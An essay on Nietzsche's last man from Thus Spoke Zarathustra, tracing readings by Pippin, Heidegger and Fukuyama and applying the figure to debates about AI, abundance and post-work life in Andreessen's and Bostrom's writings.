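# Nietzsche's Last Man as a Warning about Comfortable AI-Enabled Utopias

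## What does Nietzsche say about the last man, and how has he been read?

The last man (German *letzter Mensch*) is a figure in the prologue of Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, a philosophical fiction whose first part came out in 1883. He is comfortable, healthy and content, and he no longer aspires to anything beyond himself. Writers on artificial intelligence bring him up when they ask what would follow if the technology worked. An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals its makers or users intend, or goals that are good for people. If such systems gave everybody comfort, health and free time, would the people who lived this way be last men, and would that be a reason not to want this future?

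The name "last man" is better known than Nietzsche's passage about him, which is about a page long. Much of what people now attribute to the last man is not in that passage.

### The speech in the market place

Nietzsche named his hero after the Persian prophet Zoroaster, who he thought originated the opposition between good and evil. His Zarathustra has lived alone in the mountains for ten years and comes down because he has more wisdom than he can use and wants to give it away. In the woods he meets an old hermit who spends his days praising God, and he walks on amazed that the man has not heard that God is dead. If Europeans have lost the beliefs that once gave them a purpose, the likely result is nihilism, in which the highest values lose their hold and nothing seems worth striving for. Zarathustra thinks he has the remedy for this condition.

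In the nearest town, Zarathustra preaches to a crowd waiting in the market place to see a tightrope walker. He teaches that humanity should take as its goal the overman (*Übermensch*, "Superman" in older translations), a higher being who will make present-day humans look as apes look beside us. (*Mensch* means a human being of either sex, which is why Adrian Del Caro's Cambridge translation calls the overman's opposite the "last human being".) Zarathustra tells his listeners to stay faithful to the earth and distrust promises of another world. He says the greatest thing they could experience is an hour of contempt in which their own happiness nauseates them as "a pitiful contentment". This attack on contentment comes two sections before the last man appears. Somebody shouts that they have heard enough about the tightrope walker and would now like to see him. Everyone laughs, and the performer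 takes the shout as his cue and starts work.

Zarathustra tries again. He says that humanity is a rope over an abyss, stretched between animal and overman, and he lists at length the people he loves, all of whom sacrifice themselves for something greater than they are. This fails too, and at the start of the fifth section he changes tactics. The crowd is proud of its *Bildung*, its education or culture, which sets it above goatherds, so it hates to hear the word "contempt" applied to it. He decides to appeal to that pride by describing the most contemptible thing there is, expecting the crowd to recoil from it.

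Zarathustra tells the crowd that the last men say "We invented happiness" and blink. They have left the regions where living was hard because they need warmth, and they still love their neighbours and rub against them for the same reason. They regard illness and mistrust as sins and watch where they step. They take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams, and a lot at the end for a pleasant death. They still work, because work is entertainment, but they take care that it doesn't strain them. Nobody becomes poor or rich any more, and nobody wants to rule or obey, because all of these are too much trouble. Everyone wants the same and is the same, and anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. They are clever, know everything that has ever happened, and never run out of things to mock. They quarrel but soon make up, to avoid upsetting their stomachs. They have a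 small pleasure for the day and another for the night, but they are careful of their health.

The last man works, after a fashion, keeps well informed and looks after his body, though he is popularly pictured as idle, stupefied and fed by machines. No tyrant drugs him or locks him up, and dissenters enter the madhouse voluntarily. There are no machines in the speech. Zarathustra never explains who grows the food or how poverty ended, and mentions only that people have come to find both poverty and wealth burdensome. Anyone who uses the last man in an argument about automation therefore has to get the economics from somewhere else. The last man finds striving a burden, but he lives a long time and reports no dissatisfaction, though summaries often describe him as tired of life.

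At this point the crowd interrupts Zarathustra. They shout that he should make them into these last men, and that he can have the overman as a present, which returns the gift he had told the hermit he was bringing mankind. The offer sounds at least half like a joke at his expense. These people came for a circus act, they are whooping and clicking their tongues, and Zarathustra himself notices "ice in their laughter". Reading the scene as a population weighing two futures and voting for comfort is therefore probably too solemn. But his attempt to shame them has certainly failed. He expected his description to revolt them, and they found it attractive or, at worst, funny.

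### Why Zarathustra finds him contemptible

Just before the amusing list of habits, Zarathustra makes his criticism through the image of a bow. He foresees a time when nobody will aim "the arrow of their longing" at anything higher than humanity, and when the bowstring will no longer know how to hum. An arrow flies only from a string under tension, and tension is uncomfortable. In the previous section he had described the people he loves as arrows of longing for another shore, so an attentive listener would have recognized the missing arrow, but nobody in the crowd had been paying attention.

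Zarathustra also says that one must have chaos in oneself to give birth to a dancing star. He does not explain the chaos, but in context it seems to be whatever is still unsettled in a person, the conflicts that an easier life would have smoothed away. He assures the crowd that they still have it. The last man has none, and he asks what love, creation, longing and a star are without wanting an answer, because the words no longer mean anything to him.

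The hardest of these ideas is that the most contemptible human being is the one who can no longer despise himself. The reasoning is probably that a person can despise himself only if he has a standard and senses that he has fallen short of it, rather than that self-hatred is good. Someone who recognises nothing higher than his present condition cannot fall short, so he will feel no contempt for himself however he lives. Zarathustra comes close to saying this when he says that he loves the great despisers because they are also the great venerators. He treats the last man's peace of mind as a symptom of lacking such a standard, but he never argues that a life is worse for a lack that nobody feels.

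How readers understand the last man depends partly on the translation. In Thomas Common's older English version of *Zarathustra's Prologue*, the last men say that they have "discovered" happiness. The German, in Project Gutenberg's 2005 edition of Nietzsche's *Also sprach Zarathustra*, is *erfunden*, "invented"; the word for discovered would be *entdeckt*. "Discovered" implies that happiness was already there and that the last men might be right about what it is, whereas "invented" implies that they made it to suit their own wish for something warm, digestible and low in risk. The same verb occurs a page earlier, where Zarathustra praises the person who "works and invents" in order to build a house for the overman. Because Common uses "inventeth" there and "discovered" here, his readers cannot see that the last men also work and invent, but with no aim beyond themselves.

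Common also translates Nietzsche's description of the soil of humanity, *arm und zahm* (poor and tame), as "poor and exhausted." Soil becomes exhausted through overuse, whereas taming is something people do to animals and, in Nietzsche's opinion, to themselves. He returned to the idea of taming later.

### The last man in Nietzsche's other writings

In a notebook from the winter of 1882–83, Nietzsche wrote that the last man is the opposite of the overman and that he had created the two together. The last man's comforts therefore do not define him, since two people with the same house, diet and working hours could differ completely in whether they look to anything above themselves.

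Nietzsche gives his fullest account of the idea in ordinary prose in the *First Essay* of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), where he speaks for himself and does not use the name "last man". He is repelled that the Europeans of his day no longer give anyone cause for fear. The "tame man" has learned to regard himself as the goal and summit of history. Nietzsche finds Europe's greatest danger in this "dwarfing and levelling" because the sight of it makes the spectator tired of man, and he says that this tiredness is what nihilism now amounts to. He grants that the tame man himself still says yes to life, and even has some right to think well of himself, considering how sickly his neighbours are. In the Prologue, too, the last men are cheerful, and Zarathustra is sad at the end of the scene.

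In *Ecce Homo*, the autobiography he wrote in 1888 (in English in 1911), Nietzsche applies the term "the last men" to respectable people of his own time. He explains in the fourth section of "Why I Am a Destiny" that it is one of Zarathustra's names for the good, meaning the harmless, benevolent people whom conventional morality admires. He calls them the most harmful kind of human being because they preserve themselves at the expense of truth and of the future. In Zarathustra's market place speech, by contrast, the last man worries about his stomach and is still to come. Prologue 9 links the two descriptions, since Zarathustra says there that the good and the just most hate the creator, who breaks their tables of values.

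### Four readings

The philosopher Robert Pippin, in his introduction to the 2006 Cambridge edition of Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, starts from the image of the bow and describes nihilism as "a kind of collective failure of desire". He thinks the more usual descriptions of nihilism, as a discovery (God is dead, values have no foundation) or a loss of nerve, miss what goes wrong in the market place, where Zarathustra offers something nobody wants. On Pippin's account, the book takes its strange form, with its songs, animals and dreams, because Nietzsche is trying to arouse a longing, which argument cannot do. Pippin finds the same thought in the preface to *Beyond Good and Evil*, where Nietzsche writes that the long struggle against Christianity has left the European spirit under tension like a drawn bow, and that the democratic Enlightenment has tried to unbend it.

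This reading stays closest of the four to the words of the speech. Its difficulty is that the last men still want many things, including warmth, health and agreeable dreams, and the crowd loudly demands to join them. They have lost the desire for something beyond their present selves, not desire itself, and calling that loss a failure requires a reason to rank that desire above the wish to be warm. Pippin is clear that Nietzsche cannot take this reason from God, a fixed human nature or any objective ideal. Nietzsche can only offer an example and hope that it shames and attracts, which may well work on some readers but gives the others no reason to change their minds.

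In the lectures published as *What Is Called Thinking?*, Martin Heidegger takes the last man to be man as he has existed up to now and asks whether he is fit for power. He returns to the question in *Who Is Nietzsche's Zarathustra?* (1967), asking whether man as he has been so far is "prepared to assume dominion over the whole earth". Heidegger sees a danger in modern technology giving enormous powers to a creature that cannot look beyond itself. He makes much of the last man's blinking, which Nietzsche mentions four times in the speech. He takes it to mean seeing only the glittering surface of things and tacitly agreeing with everyone else to look no further. On his reading, "We invented happiness" describes a programme in which sociology, psychology and psychotherapy place all people in identical conditions of identical happiness. For Heidegger, the overman is the human being who has finally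 come into his own nature, not a conqueror. The way to him is through deliverance from revenge, which Heidegger, following a later chapter of *Zarathustra*, understands as the will's revulsion against time and a past it cannot change.

Heidegger explicitly connects the last man to technology, but the connection is his own. He concedes that Nietzsche never ties the blinking to a theory of how people form ideas. Nothing in the Prologue concerns the government of the planet, and its last men find ruling too burdensome, which makes them odd candidates for masters of the earth. And if man so far is already the last man, Zarathustra should not have told the crowd that it still had chaos in it. Heidegger is better on the line about the last man living longest. He takes it to mean that this type has great staying power, and the text supports this reading. Nietzsche gives no reason to expect a society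 of last men to collapse from its own emptiness.

One can also read the speech politically, as an attack on equality and on the utilitarian idea that the best society is the one with the most happiness. Several passages support this reading. Zarathustra describes one herd without a shepherd, in which everyone is the same. In the *Genealogy* Nietzsche names levelling as Europe's greatest danger, and in *Ecce Homo* he lists the altruistic ideal of the English philosopher Herbert Spencer among those that would diminish humanity. Francis Fukuyama interprets the last man along these lines in his 1992 argument about liberal democracy.

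Yet Nietzsche mentions no parliament, parties or rights among the last men. They are equal because they all want the same things, whereas citizens with equal rights may want very different ones. The crowd in the market place is hardly egalitarian either, since it looks down on goatherds. Utilitarians could also find the last men disappointing. Nietzsche calls their pleasures *Lüstchen*, a diminutive, and people who avoid every strain have probably not reached the greatest sum of happiness open to them. The other half of Nietzsche's comparison also matters for those who accept the political reading. The *First Essay* contrasts the tame man with the aristocratic raider, whom Nietzsche calls a beast of prey and imagines coming home in high spirits from murder and arson. He says he would a hundred times rather fear and admire such people than live in safety among the stunted. One can worry about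 comfort without sharing that preference.

The remaining reading is based on the story around the speech. Pippin points out that Zarathustra is no more Nietzsche than Prospero is Shakespeare, and that Nietzsche announced the book as a parody as well as a tragedy. The Prologue is the only place where Zarathustra tries lecturing to the public, and Pippin calls the attempt "a pretty unambiguous failure". Afterward, a jester leaps over the tightrope walker in the middle of the rope, and the tightrope walker loses his balance and falls. Zarathustra kneels beside the dying man and tells him that he made danger his vocation and that there is "nothing contemptible about that". In his speech Zarathustra had called the last man contemptible, and he now declines to apply the word to the one person in the square who took a risk. He carries the body out of town. The next day, in Prologue 9, he resolves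 to speak to companions and never again to the people.

On this reading, the episode is about a mistake in method. Zarathustra tried to shame his listeners by describing a life he found contemptible, but shame works only on people who already share the standard. Those who shared it did not need the speech, and the rest found the life he described appealing. Anyone who reads the passage aloud to a contented public risks the same response. Zarathustra's mistake is also a good reason not to treat the speech as doctrine that Nietzsche simply put into a prophet's mouth.

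Zarathustra gives up on the crowd, but this does not show that Nietzsche thought the warning about the last man false. Zarathustra keeps his goal, and in *Zarathustra's Prologue* he promises almost immediately to show his new companions the stairs that lead up to the overman. Nietzsche made the complaint again in his own voice in 1887 and 1888.

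## Why did Fukuyama think liberal democracy might produce last men?

Nietzsche never says who governs the last men. In *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama (1992) suggests that the citizens of a successful liberal democracy may turn into them. The book expands "The End of History?", an essay the American political scientist published in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. By "history" he means the development of human societies from tribes and monarchies to modern states, which he treats as a single process with a direction. History ends when there is no better principle of government left to discover. Wars and elections continue, and countries may still fall back into dictatorship. But he argues that liberal democracy may have no serious rival left as an ideal, and that the injustices of actual democracies come from applying liberty and equality incompletely.

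Most of the book defends this claim. In its fifth and final part, where the last man appears, Fukuyama looks for what might be wrong with it.

### Science and the struggle for recognition

Fukuyama thinks two forces have pushed history in one direction. One is natural science, whose results accumulate. States that want to stay independent must match their rivals' weapons, so they have to modernise. Science also opens the same productive possibilities to every country, so industrial societies grow alike, with cities, central governments and mass schooling. They also adopt markets, because central planning could bring a country to the level of Europe in the 1950s but worked badly in the economy that came after. But this process does not require democracy. Bismarck's Germany, Meiji Japan and Singapore combined advanced technology and capitalism with authoritarian rule. If people had only desire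 and reason, he says, they would have been content in Franco's Spain.

He explains why they were not by drawing on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, as interpreted by Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught a famous seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. In this account, history begins with a fight to the death over prestige. Each fighter wants the other to recognise him as a human being, and risks his life to show that he is one. One gives in out of fear and becomes a slave. Neither is satisfied, because nobody recognises the slave, and the master is recognised only by someone he doesn't regard as fully human. The French and American revolutions solve this problem by making all citizens recognise one another, while the state recognises each of them by granting rights. Kojève therefore dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena.

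Long before Hegel, Plato divided the soul into desire, reason and *thymos*, the part that wants recognition of its worth. Thymos makes people angry when others rate them too low, and ashamed when they fall below their own estimate of themselves. Fukuyama coined the words *isothymia* for the desire to be recognised as the equal of others and *megalothymia* for the desire to be recognised as superior. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he illustrated isothymia with the campaign for gay marriage. Civil unions could have settled questions of inheritance, he argued, but couples wanted marriage because they wanted others to grant their love the same dignity. He explained the failure of communism similarly, saying that communist states provided jobs and health care but gave people no say in how the country was run.

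### Is recognition that everyone receives worth having?

Liberal democracy thus satisfies isothymia well. In the chapter "Men without Chests", Fukuyama presents Nietzsche's objection that recognition given to everybody may not be worth much. Hegel thought democracy had made slaves their own masters, but Nietzsche saw it as the slaves' victory. His last man is the victorious slave, who still puts comfort and survival first.

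Fukuyama questions whether recognition is worth much if everyone receives it, recalling Groucho Marx's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. After the East German revolution of 1989, everybody received the same rights, including people who had been content under the old regime and those who had worked for its secret police. The value of recognition also depends on who gives it. A physicist would rather have the respect of the best physicists than of *Time* magazine. Self-respect, in turn, requires a standard one can fail to meet. Fukuyama criticises the American self-esteem movement, for which California set up an official commission in 1987, because it assures people of their worth whatever they do. A father who has gone back to drinking will know it despite such assurances. His point is close to Zarathustra's remark about the man who can no longer despise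 himself.

Fukuyama suspects we would find people contemptible if equal rights satisfied them completely. But if some people remained dissatisfied, democracy would have a weakness that more equality could not cure.

The objection is much stronger against praise than against rights. A vote doesn't become worthless because the neighbours have one, and the couples in Fukuyama's marriage example wanted what everybody else already had. But admiration loses value when everyone gets it, because it is meant to single people out. So equal recognition can be valuable and still leave some people wanting admiration, which it cannot give them.

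Fukuyama also blamed modern education. Nietzsche held that people achieve great things only within a "horizon", a set of beliefs they do not question. Students of history learn that there have been countless horizons, and that men killed each other over loyalties that later looked like silly prejudices. The last man therefore will not risk his life for any cause, and he congratulates himself on his tolerance. He worries about his health because nobody disputes its value. Fukuyama thought this was why Americans felt free to criticise a man's smoking but not his religion. A critic in UnHerd replied that he had underestimated how zealous and morally certain liberals can become. The critic seems right on this point, because people can learn that values have varied through history and still hold their own with great confidence.

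### Contentment, or a revolt against it

If liberal democracy offers only thin recognition, people may settle for it. Kojève described the extreme case. He defined man by the struggle for recognition and by work, so people who had both recognition and abundance would no longer be human in his sense, but would live on as contented animals, without art or philosophy. Fukuyama compares them to a dog that sleeps in the sun all day as long as someone feeds it, and never worries that its career as a dog has stagnated. Kojève was not much upset by the prospect, and spent the rest of his working life as an official helping to build the European Community.

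Kojève did revise his view, in a footnote, after a trip to Japan in the late 1950s. Japan had gone through several centuries of peace under the shoguns without its people turning into animals. They had developed Noh theatre, flower arranging and the tea ceremony, which serve no political or economic purpose but have masters, novices, competing schools and strict ideas of better and worse. Kojève called this snobbery and suggested, playfully, that the West would go the same way. Fukuyama regards it as megalothymia without the content. But the tea master does rather well when judged by Zarathustra's image of the bow, because he strains to meet a standard above him and a clumsy performance can make him ashamed. If that is enough, peace and plenty need not produce last men. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why a standard must serve some further purpose before it can ennoble people.

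The other danger is that people refuse to settle for comfort. Fukuyama raised it at the end of his 1989 essay, in lines Matt Johnson quotes in Quillette's *Last Man Standing*. He wrote that the end of history would be "a very sad time", when solving technical problems and meeting consumer demands would replace daring and idealism, and that the prospect of "centuries of boredom" might start history up again. But Louis Menand, in The New Yorker's *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History* (2018), quoted the part about endless technical problems and added "sounds good to me".

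In the book, Fukuyama argues that this boredom is dangerous because people who cannot fight for a just cause, an earlier generation having won it, will fight against it. He gives two main examples. He says the Paris students of 1968 were mostly pampered children of one of the freest and richest societies on earth, and rebelled because their lives lacked struggle. In the summer of 1914, after a century without a continent-wide conflict, crowds in Berlin and other capitals cheered for war. He grants that the alliance system, military doctrine and reckless leaders helped cause the war, but thinks many Europeans also wanted it because civilian life was dull and lonely. He quotes a German law student on his way to the front who called war stupid and unworthy of human beings, but believed that the readiness to sacrifice mattered, whatever the object.

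The law student is good evidence because he said what he wanted. The 1968 student protests are much weaker evidence, because Fukuyama calls the substance of the protest a matter of indifference and infers the students' boredom from their prosperity. Any protest in a rich country would confirm the theory by that method.

Fukuyama did not settle on which danger was greater. In the America of 1992, he saw earnest young people filling out their résumés for law school and thought them far likelier to become last men than warriors. But he expected megalothymia to threaten democracy more, in the end, than any excessive demand for equality. He argues that natural differences between people limit what egalitarian fanatics can achieve, as he thought they had under communism. Ambition is harder to deal with because a democracy needs it. Without people who want to excel, he argues, a society would have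 dull art, poor government and second-rate technology, and could not defend itself against more ambitious neighbours.

### Where can ambition go?

Democracies therefore need harmless outlets for ambitious people, and Fukuyama considers business the most important. Men like Henry Ford and Andrew Carnegie had more money than they could spend and kept working for a kind of glory, so the classic entrepreneur is not a last man. Business also keeps such people out of politics and the army. Fukuyama suggests that Athens would have done better if Alcibiades had been able to build steam engines instead of leading the city into a ruinous invasion of Sicily. Elections are another outlet, although constitutional checks leave the winners little room for mastery except in foreign policy. Dangerous sports are a third. The Alpine climber recreates hardship, disease and the risk of violent death to be the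 first of his nationality up a particular mountain.

Most people never climb mountains or found companies. For them, Fukuyama looks to the local associations that the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville admired in American democracy in the 1830s. Members of a church or a militant union know each other personally and are asked to give something up. Fukuyama describes strong community life as democracy's best guarantee against last men, but he argues that liberalism weakens it. People who treat obligations as contracts leave when those obligations become too demanding, and they move from city to city for work. Tolerance makes it hard for a group to insist on moral rules that exclude others. He concludes that communities will not recover unless individuals give back some of their rights and accept the return of certain forms of intolerance. That is a large sacrifice, and he does not specify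 which rights he has in mind.

Fukuyama expected these outlets to satisfy most people but doubted that they would satisfy the most ambitious. He wrote that there might be reserves of idealism that nobody could exhaust by becoming a climber, a politician like George Bush or "a developer like Donald Trump". Business was supposed to occupy such people for life, but Trump left it for the presidency. According to Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), Fukuyama now sees him and Vladimir Putin as men who look back to an age of heroic conflict and reject the constraints of liberal democracy. One career is weak evidence about entrepreneurs in general, but the outlets have to work for the few people who are dangerous without them.

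### What Fukuyama changes in Nietzsche

Fukuyama accepts much of Nietzsche's psychology but rejects his morality. He thinks unbridled megalothymia had horrendous results in the twentieth century. Masters had once distinguished themselves by risking their lives in battle, but in the world wars governments imposed that risk on millions, who died anonymously. Nuclear weapons have since made unbridled megalothymia more dangerous. Like Plato, Fukuyama believes the best regime satisfies desire, reason and thymos together, and he thinks liberal democracy comes closer to this than any known alternative. He uses the last man to ask how a good system might fail, whereas Nietzsche had no wish to preserve that system.

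Fukuyama also changes what the last man lacks. In his account it is megalothymia, the desire to be recognised as superior, and he claims that nobody can surpass himself without it. But Zarathustra's arrow of longing requires no audience, and nothing in his speech suggests that the people he loves want applause. Fukuyama himself quotes Tocqueville's opinion that Blaise Pascal, the mathematician and religious thinker, could never have driven himself so hard from love of fame alone. The law students also compete fiercely for status, yet Fukuyama still fears that they are last men. A craving for recognition is evidently separable from an aspiration to something higher, so a society could have plenty of the first and very little of the second.

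Fukuyama and Nietzsche also differ over how long last men would endure. Fukuyama thinks that thymos belongs to human nature and that some people will always resist being undifferentiated members of a comfortable society. Moyn (2026), in *Francis Fukuyama Between Meme and Man*, traces this view to a combination of Hegel's progressive history and a belief in a permanent human nature that Fukuyama took from the school of the philosopher Leo Strauss. Fukuyama therefore worries mainly about the people who refuse to become last men, whereas Nietzsche feared that nobody would refuse.

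### What he says now

In September 2026 Fukuyama published a memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*. He complains in it about half a dozen times, by Moyn's count, that critics never read the dark final pages of the essay or the last chapters of the book. His diagnosis is largely unchanged. In passages quoted by Quillette, he writes that megalothymia drives tyrants as well as every kind of excellence, and that the rich democracies have problems of "extraordinary affluence" rather than deprivation. His interviewer at Prospect found that he thinks the populist wave vindicates his warning about boredom, and the interviewer was surprised at how little weight he gave to decades of stagnant wages.

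Mounk put several of the many competing explanations to Fukuyama, including economic decline, cultural and demographic change, social media and the failures of elites, and asked what the language of recognition adds. Fukuyama replied by distinguishing extrinsic from intrinsic problems. Extrinsic problems, such as a pandemic or a foreign invasion, can shake any regime, and better policy may deal with them. Intrinsic problems come from the principles of liberalism themselves, and would be a reason to look for a different order. This is a good defence of asking whether comfort and equality produce their own discontents, though it doesn't establish that they produced this one.

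Some of Fukuyama's later remarks count against this explanation. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, he told Dalmia (2026), in *End of History Doesn't Mean Civil Rights Gains Can't Be Lost*, that inflation, the war and tariffs were the main reasons many former Trump voters had switched sides, though he wanted to wait for fuller analysis. Voters who left over prices may well have joined for the same reason. Fukuyama could answer that boredom and megalothymia explain the leaders and not their followers, but the followers decide elections. Complaints about recognition don't always come from boredom either. McManus (2026), in *Francis Fukuyama after the end of history*, reports that Fukuyama himself thinks liberal societies have long struggled to give all their members equal recognition. Someone who feels that the country looks down on him is moved by isothymia,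 the desire for equal recognition, and has not yet had enough recognition to grow tired of it.

In 1992 Fukuyama expected rising wealth and education to lead people to demand democracy, but he later told Mounk that China had disproved this. Its large middle class shows no great desire to open up the political system, he said, although he allows that repression may be hiding that desire. If repression is not the whole explanation, prosperity can keep people content without political recognition for longer than he supposed, and the danger of complacency deserves more attention than the danger of violence.

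In 1992 Fukuyama doubted that societies would alternate endlessly between last men and "bestial first men" fighting for prestige, because he thought modern economies would make the return to fighting hard to sustain. He has also come back to the idea of a cycle, telling Prospect that the end of history may be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which people try illiberal government, learn how bad it is and return to democracy. His explanation relies more on memory than on thymos, since young Poles who have never lived under a dictatorship can persuade themselves that Brussels is a dictatorship.

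## Would AI and abundance produce the last man or prevent him?

Fukuyama looked for last men among the satisfied citizens of rich democracies, while the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen looks for them among people who want to slow technology down. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he holds that everything good follows from economic growth, that only technology can keep growth going, and that AI is a "universal problem solver". Near the end he lists his enemies, including stagnation, the precautionary principle and the universal state that Kojève thought would end history. The list ends with Nietzsche's last man, whom he introduces with an abridged version of Zarathustra's speech.

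Andreessen thinks people turn into the last man when they stop building. His cure is therefore more growth and more AI, and in one section of the manifesto he invites readers to become "technological supermen". He also opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work, because he thinks it would make people "zoo animals" for the state to farm.

### Andreessen's last man and his critics'

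Andreessen starts quoting just after the image of the bow and marks further cuts with ellipses. These cuts remove most of the details about comfort: the last men's search for warmth and the neighbours they rub against, their belief that illness is a sin, the poison that gives them pleasant dreams, and the small pleasures they enjoy while looking after their health. The remaining description is of someone small, conformist and sneering, and could easily describe a regulator. Elsewhere, Andreessen praises technology for supplying some of what he cut, crediting it with indoor heating and vaccines and saying that energy brings "light, safety, and warmth".

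Andreessen may simply have wanted a shorter quotation. But he keeps Zarathustra's complaint that everyone wants the same, even though he had earlier praised products for being the same for everyone. He quoted Andy Warhol's remark that the President and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and added that this is equally true of the smartphone and the chatbot.

A reviewer in City Journal, who agrees with much of Andreessen's manifesto, objected in 2023 that the last man is a by-product of technological abundance. The reviewer thinks Nietzsche would have rejected techno-optimism as Christianity in secular form, with engineers building the Kingdom of Heaven on earth. Andreessen also took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land. The reviewer points out that Land used it for a process that human beings serve and do not control. Andreessen insists that the machine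 works for us, but if Land is right, even the supermen would not control it.

In *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), an essay for The Point, Nicholas Low argues that Andreessen's supermen would themselves be perfect last men. He starts from Nietzsche's view that meaningless suffering is the heart of nihilism. In a later chapter of *Zarathustra*, a shepherd choking on a black snake in his throat bites off its head and leaps up laughing, no longer quite human. Low takes this scene as the best hint of what an overman would be, someone for whom pointless suffering is no objection to life. Andreessen instead hopes to abolish suffering, and Low sees that hope as more of the same nihilism. Critics on the left have objected more to the supermen than to the comfort. Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen’s “Techno-Optimist Manifesto” Is Just Old-School Reactionary Elitism* (2024) treats the manifesto as familiar right-wing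 thinking that draws on Nietzsche and Hayek.

The speech gives little support to either account of where last men come from. Zarathustra mentions no technology and never says that comfort produced the last men. He says they left the hard regions because they needed warmth, so the need came before the comfort. City Journal's claim may be true of modern societies, but Nietzsche's passage contains neither that claim nor the idea that growth would cure last men.

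The critics' description of the last man is closer to Nietzsche's text, because it leaves room for his love of warmth and his care for his digestion. But Low overstates when he writes that working for a tech company is the province of the last man. An engineer who spends ten years on a rocket that may explode is not avoiding strain, and a person can want to cure malaria without thinking that suffering makes life worthless. Nietzsche's test is whether someone looks to anything above himself. Andreessen asks his readers to build something greater than themselves, and he ranks the satisfaction of building above wealth and fame, so the people he admires seem to pass. The goals he sets them are harder to judge, because many are larger quantities of what we already have, such as a thousand times the energy and fifty billion people.

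Perhaps the builders are striving while their customers get more comfortable. But a machine that solved every problem would also solve the ones that kept the builders busy. Andreessen answers with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even someone who is better than everybody else at everything gains by buying from others, because time he spends on a less valuable task is time lost to a more valuable one. Andreessen therefore expects people to have jobs however good the machines become. Under Ricardo's principle, people would still have something to sell, but the price might not support them and the work might not be demanding. People with jobs can still be last men. Zarathustra says the last men work, and Andreessen includes that line when he quotes the passage.

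### Fukuyama on losing work

In July 2025 the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Fukuyama, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, about a post-work society, in which machines do the economically necessary work and people have an income without working. Fukuyama had argued that business provides an outlet for megalothymia, and Walker wanted to know what would replace it.

Fukuyama would not accept the premise, because he thinks human desire has no limit. He said this is why billionaires get up in the morning when they could lie in bed and play video games. People can only drive so many cars, so he expects more activity to go into non-material things. Andreessen relies on the same belief. But Walker suggested that machines might satisfy the new wants more cheaply than people could. People can also want more without wanting anything higher, and the last man himself has pleasures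 for both day and night.

Fukuyama also predicted that basic income will never take hold, because people get their dignity from work. He said they see their wage as proof that they are useful to society, and that being paid for existing would not make them feel good about themselves. Andreessen rejects basic income because he fears recipients would become tame, whereas Fukuyama thinks they would be ashamed. Someone ashamed of living on a grant still has a standard he falls short of, so by Zarathustra's criterion he is not a last man, though his grandchildren might be if they never learned to feel that shame.

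Walker cited Kojève's Japanese aristocrats and wondered whether people without work would take up similarly elaborate and useless pursuits. Fukuyama answered that they largely have already, and pointed to the billions of dollars in the video game industry. He called games an outlet for thymos, but he worried that players have unlimited lives and risk nothing real. He thinks too many Americans now live in an online fantasy where reality seldom intrudes. This is a fair objection to games as preparation for politics, but a weaker one to games as a form of striving, since the aristocrats' tea ceremony didn't put anyone's life at risk either.

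Walker doubted the view, held by some people, that the landed gentry are a model for life after work, because the gentry also enjoyed recognition as masters. Machines could do the servants' work, but they presumably couldn't offer deference, or at least not in a form worth having.

By 2026 Fukuyama was more worried about jobs. He told Mounk that people understate the coming losses in services, and that people who work at computers will lose their livelihoods while plumbers and electricians keep theirs. He still called it absurd to expect, as Elon Musk does, that nobody will need money because everyone will have everything. He argued that growth depends on raw materials and that intelligence cannot remove every political obstacle. Engineers know what a good water supply for Dhaka would look like, but criminal gangs profit from the existing one and the government of Bangladesh is too weak to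 stop them.

If Fukuyama is right that many people will lose their work and that an income will not restore their standing, his own account of human psychology implies that they will be resentful. They would become last men only if they got used to the loss.

He also told Mounk of a fear that comes closer to the last man, that a generation might grow up unable to do anything without AI, much as many young people already cannot read a map. He has forgotten a lot of programming himself because Anthropic's Claude now writes code for him. In *Liberalism in the Age of AI*, Kanev (2025) similarly worries that technology will advance faster than societies' collective wisdom. He thinks AI might intensify this danger, but argues that it could ultimately strengthen liberal democracy. Helpless people can still long for things, but people often acquire a standard by practising something difficult; someone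 who has never cut a wood joint, for example, has little idea what a good one is.

Fukuyama's own hobbies count against his claim about wages. He builds furniture, computers and robots, and told Mounk that these interest him most. About thirty years ago he made a kitchen table that his family still uses every day, and it gives him a satisfaction that his books do not. Nobody paid him for the table, and he could have bought one. But he also had a career and fame, so his example cannot show that hobbies alone would sustain someone's self-respect.

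### Bostrom's solved world

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) grants the premise that Fukuyama resists. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose earlier book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of advanced AI, now supposes that everything goes well and people enter a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. His problem is close to Zarathustra's, although his own summary of the book does not mention the last man. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, does not mention the last man either, but Kirkus Reviews reports that Bostrom discusses Nietzsche.

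According to Hammerton, Bostrom considers job loss a relatively superficial problem. A society could address it with a leisure culture that teaches people to find interest and develop their abilities in activities such as art, sport and conversation. He worries more about a world where effort is pointless even in private life. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit new skills directly into their brains, so nobody would need to exercise or study.

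*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out Bostrom's series of increasingly demanding answers. People who only want to avoid wireheading, the direct stimulation of pleasure, can spend their time appreciating art and the discoveries of science. If they exhaust these, they can still drink tea, because Bostrom thinks the 162,330th cup may be no less valuable than one from a century earlier. Those who want the possibility of failure can play games or climb Everest unaided, just as climbers today choose not to take a helicopter. Those who want to matter to somebody can do things that no machine can do for them, such as competing for a team that their community cares about or honouring a grandmother who wished her descendants to remember her.

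Zarathustra would count the tea among the last man's small pleasures. The climb is different, because the climber accepts a standard he may fail to meet. But the reviewer doubts that such standards would survive. If a computer could predict from a man's genes and training exactly how much he could lift, weightlifting would hardly be a sport. Athletes in robot bodies would mostly compete over who could afford the best body.

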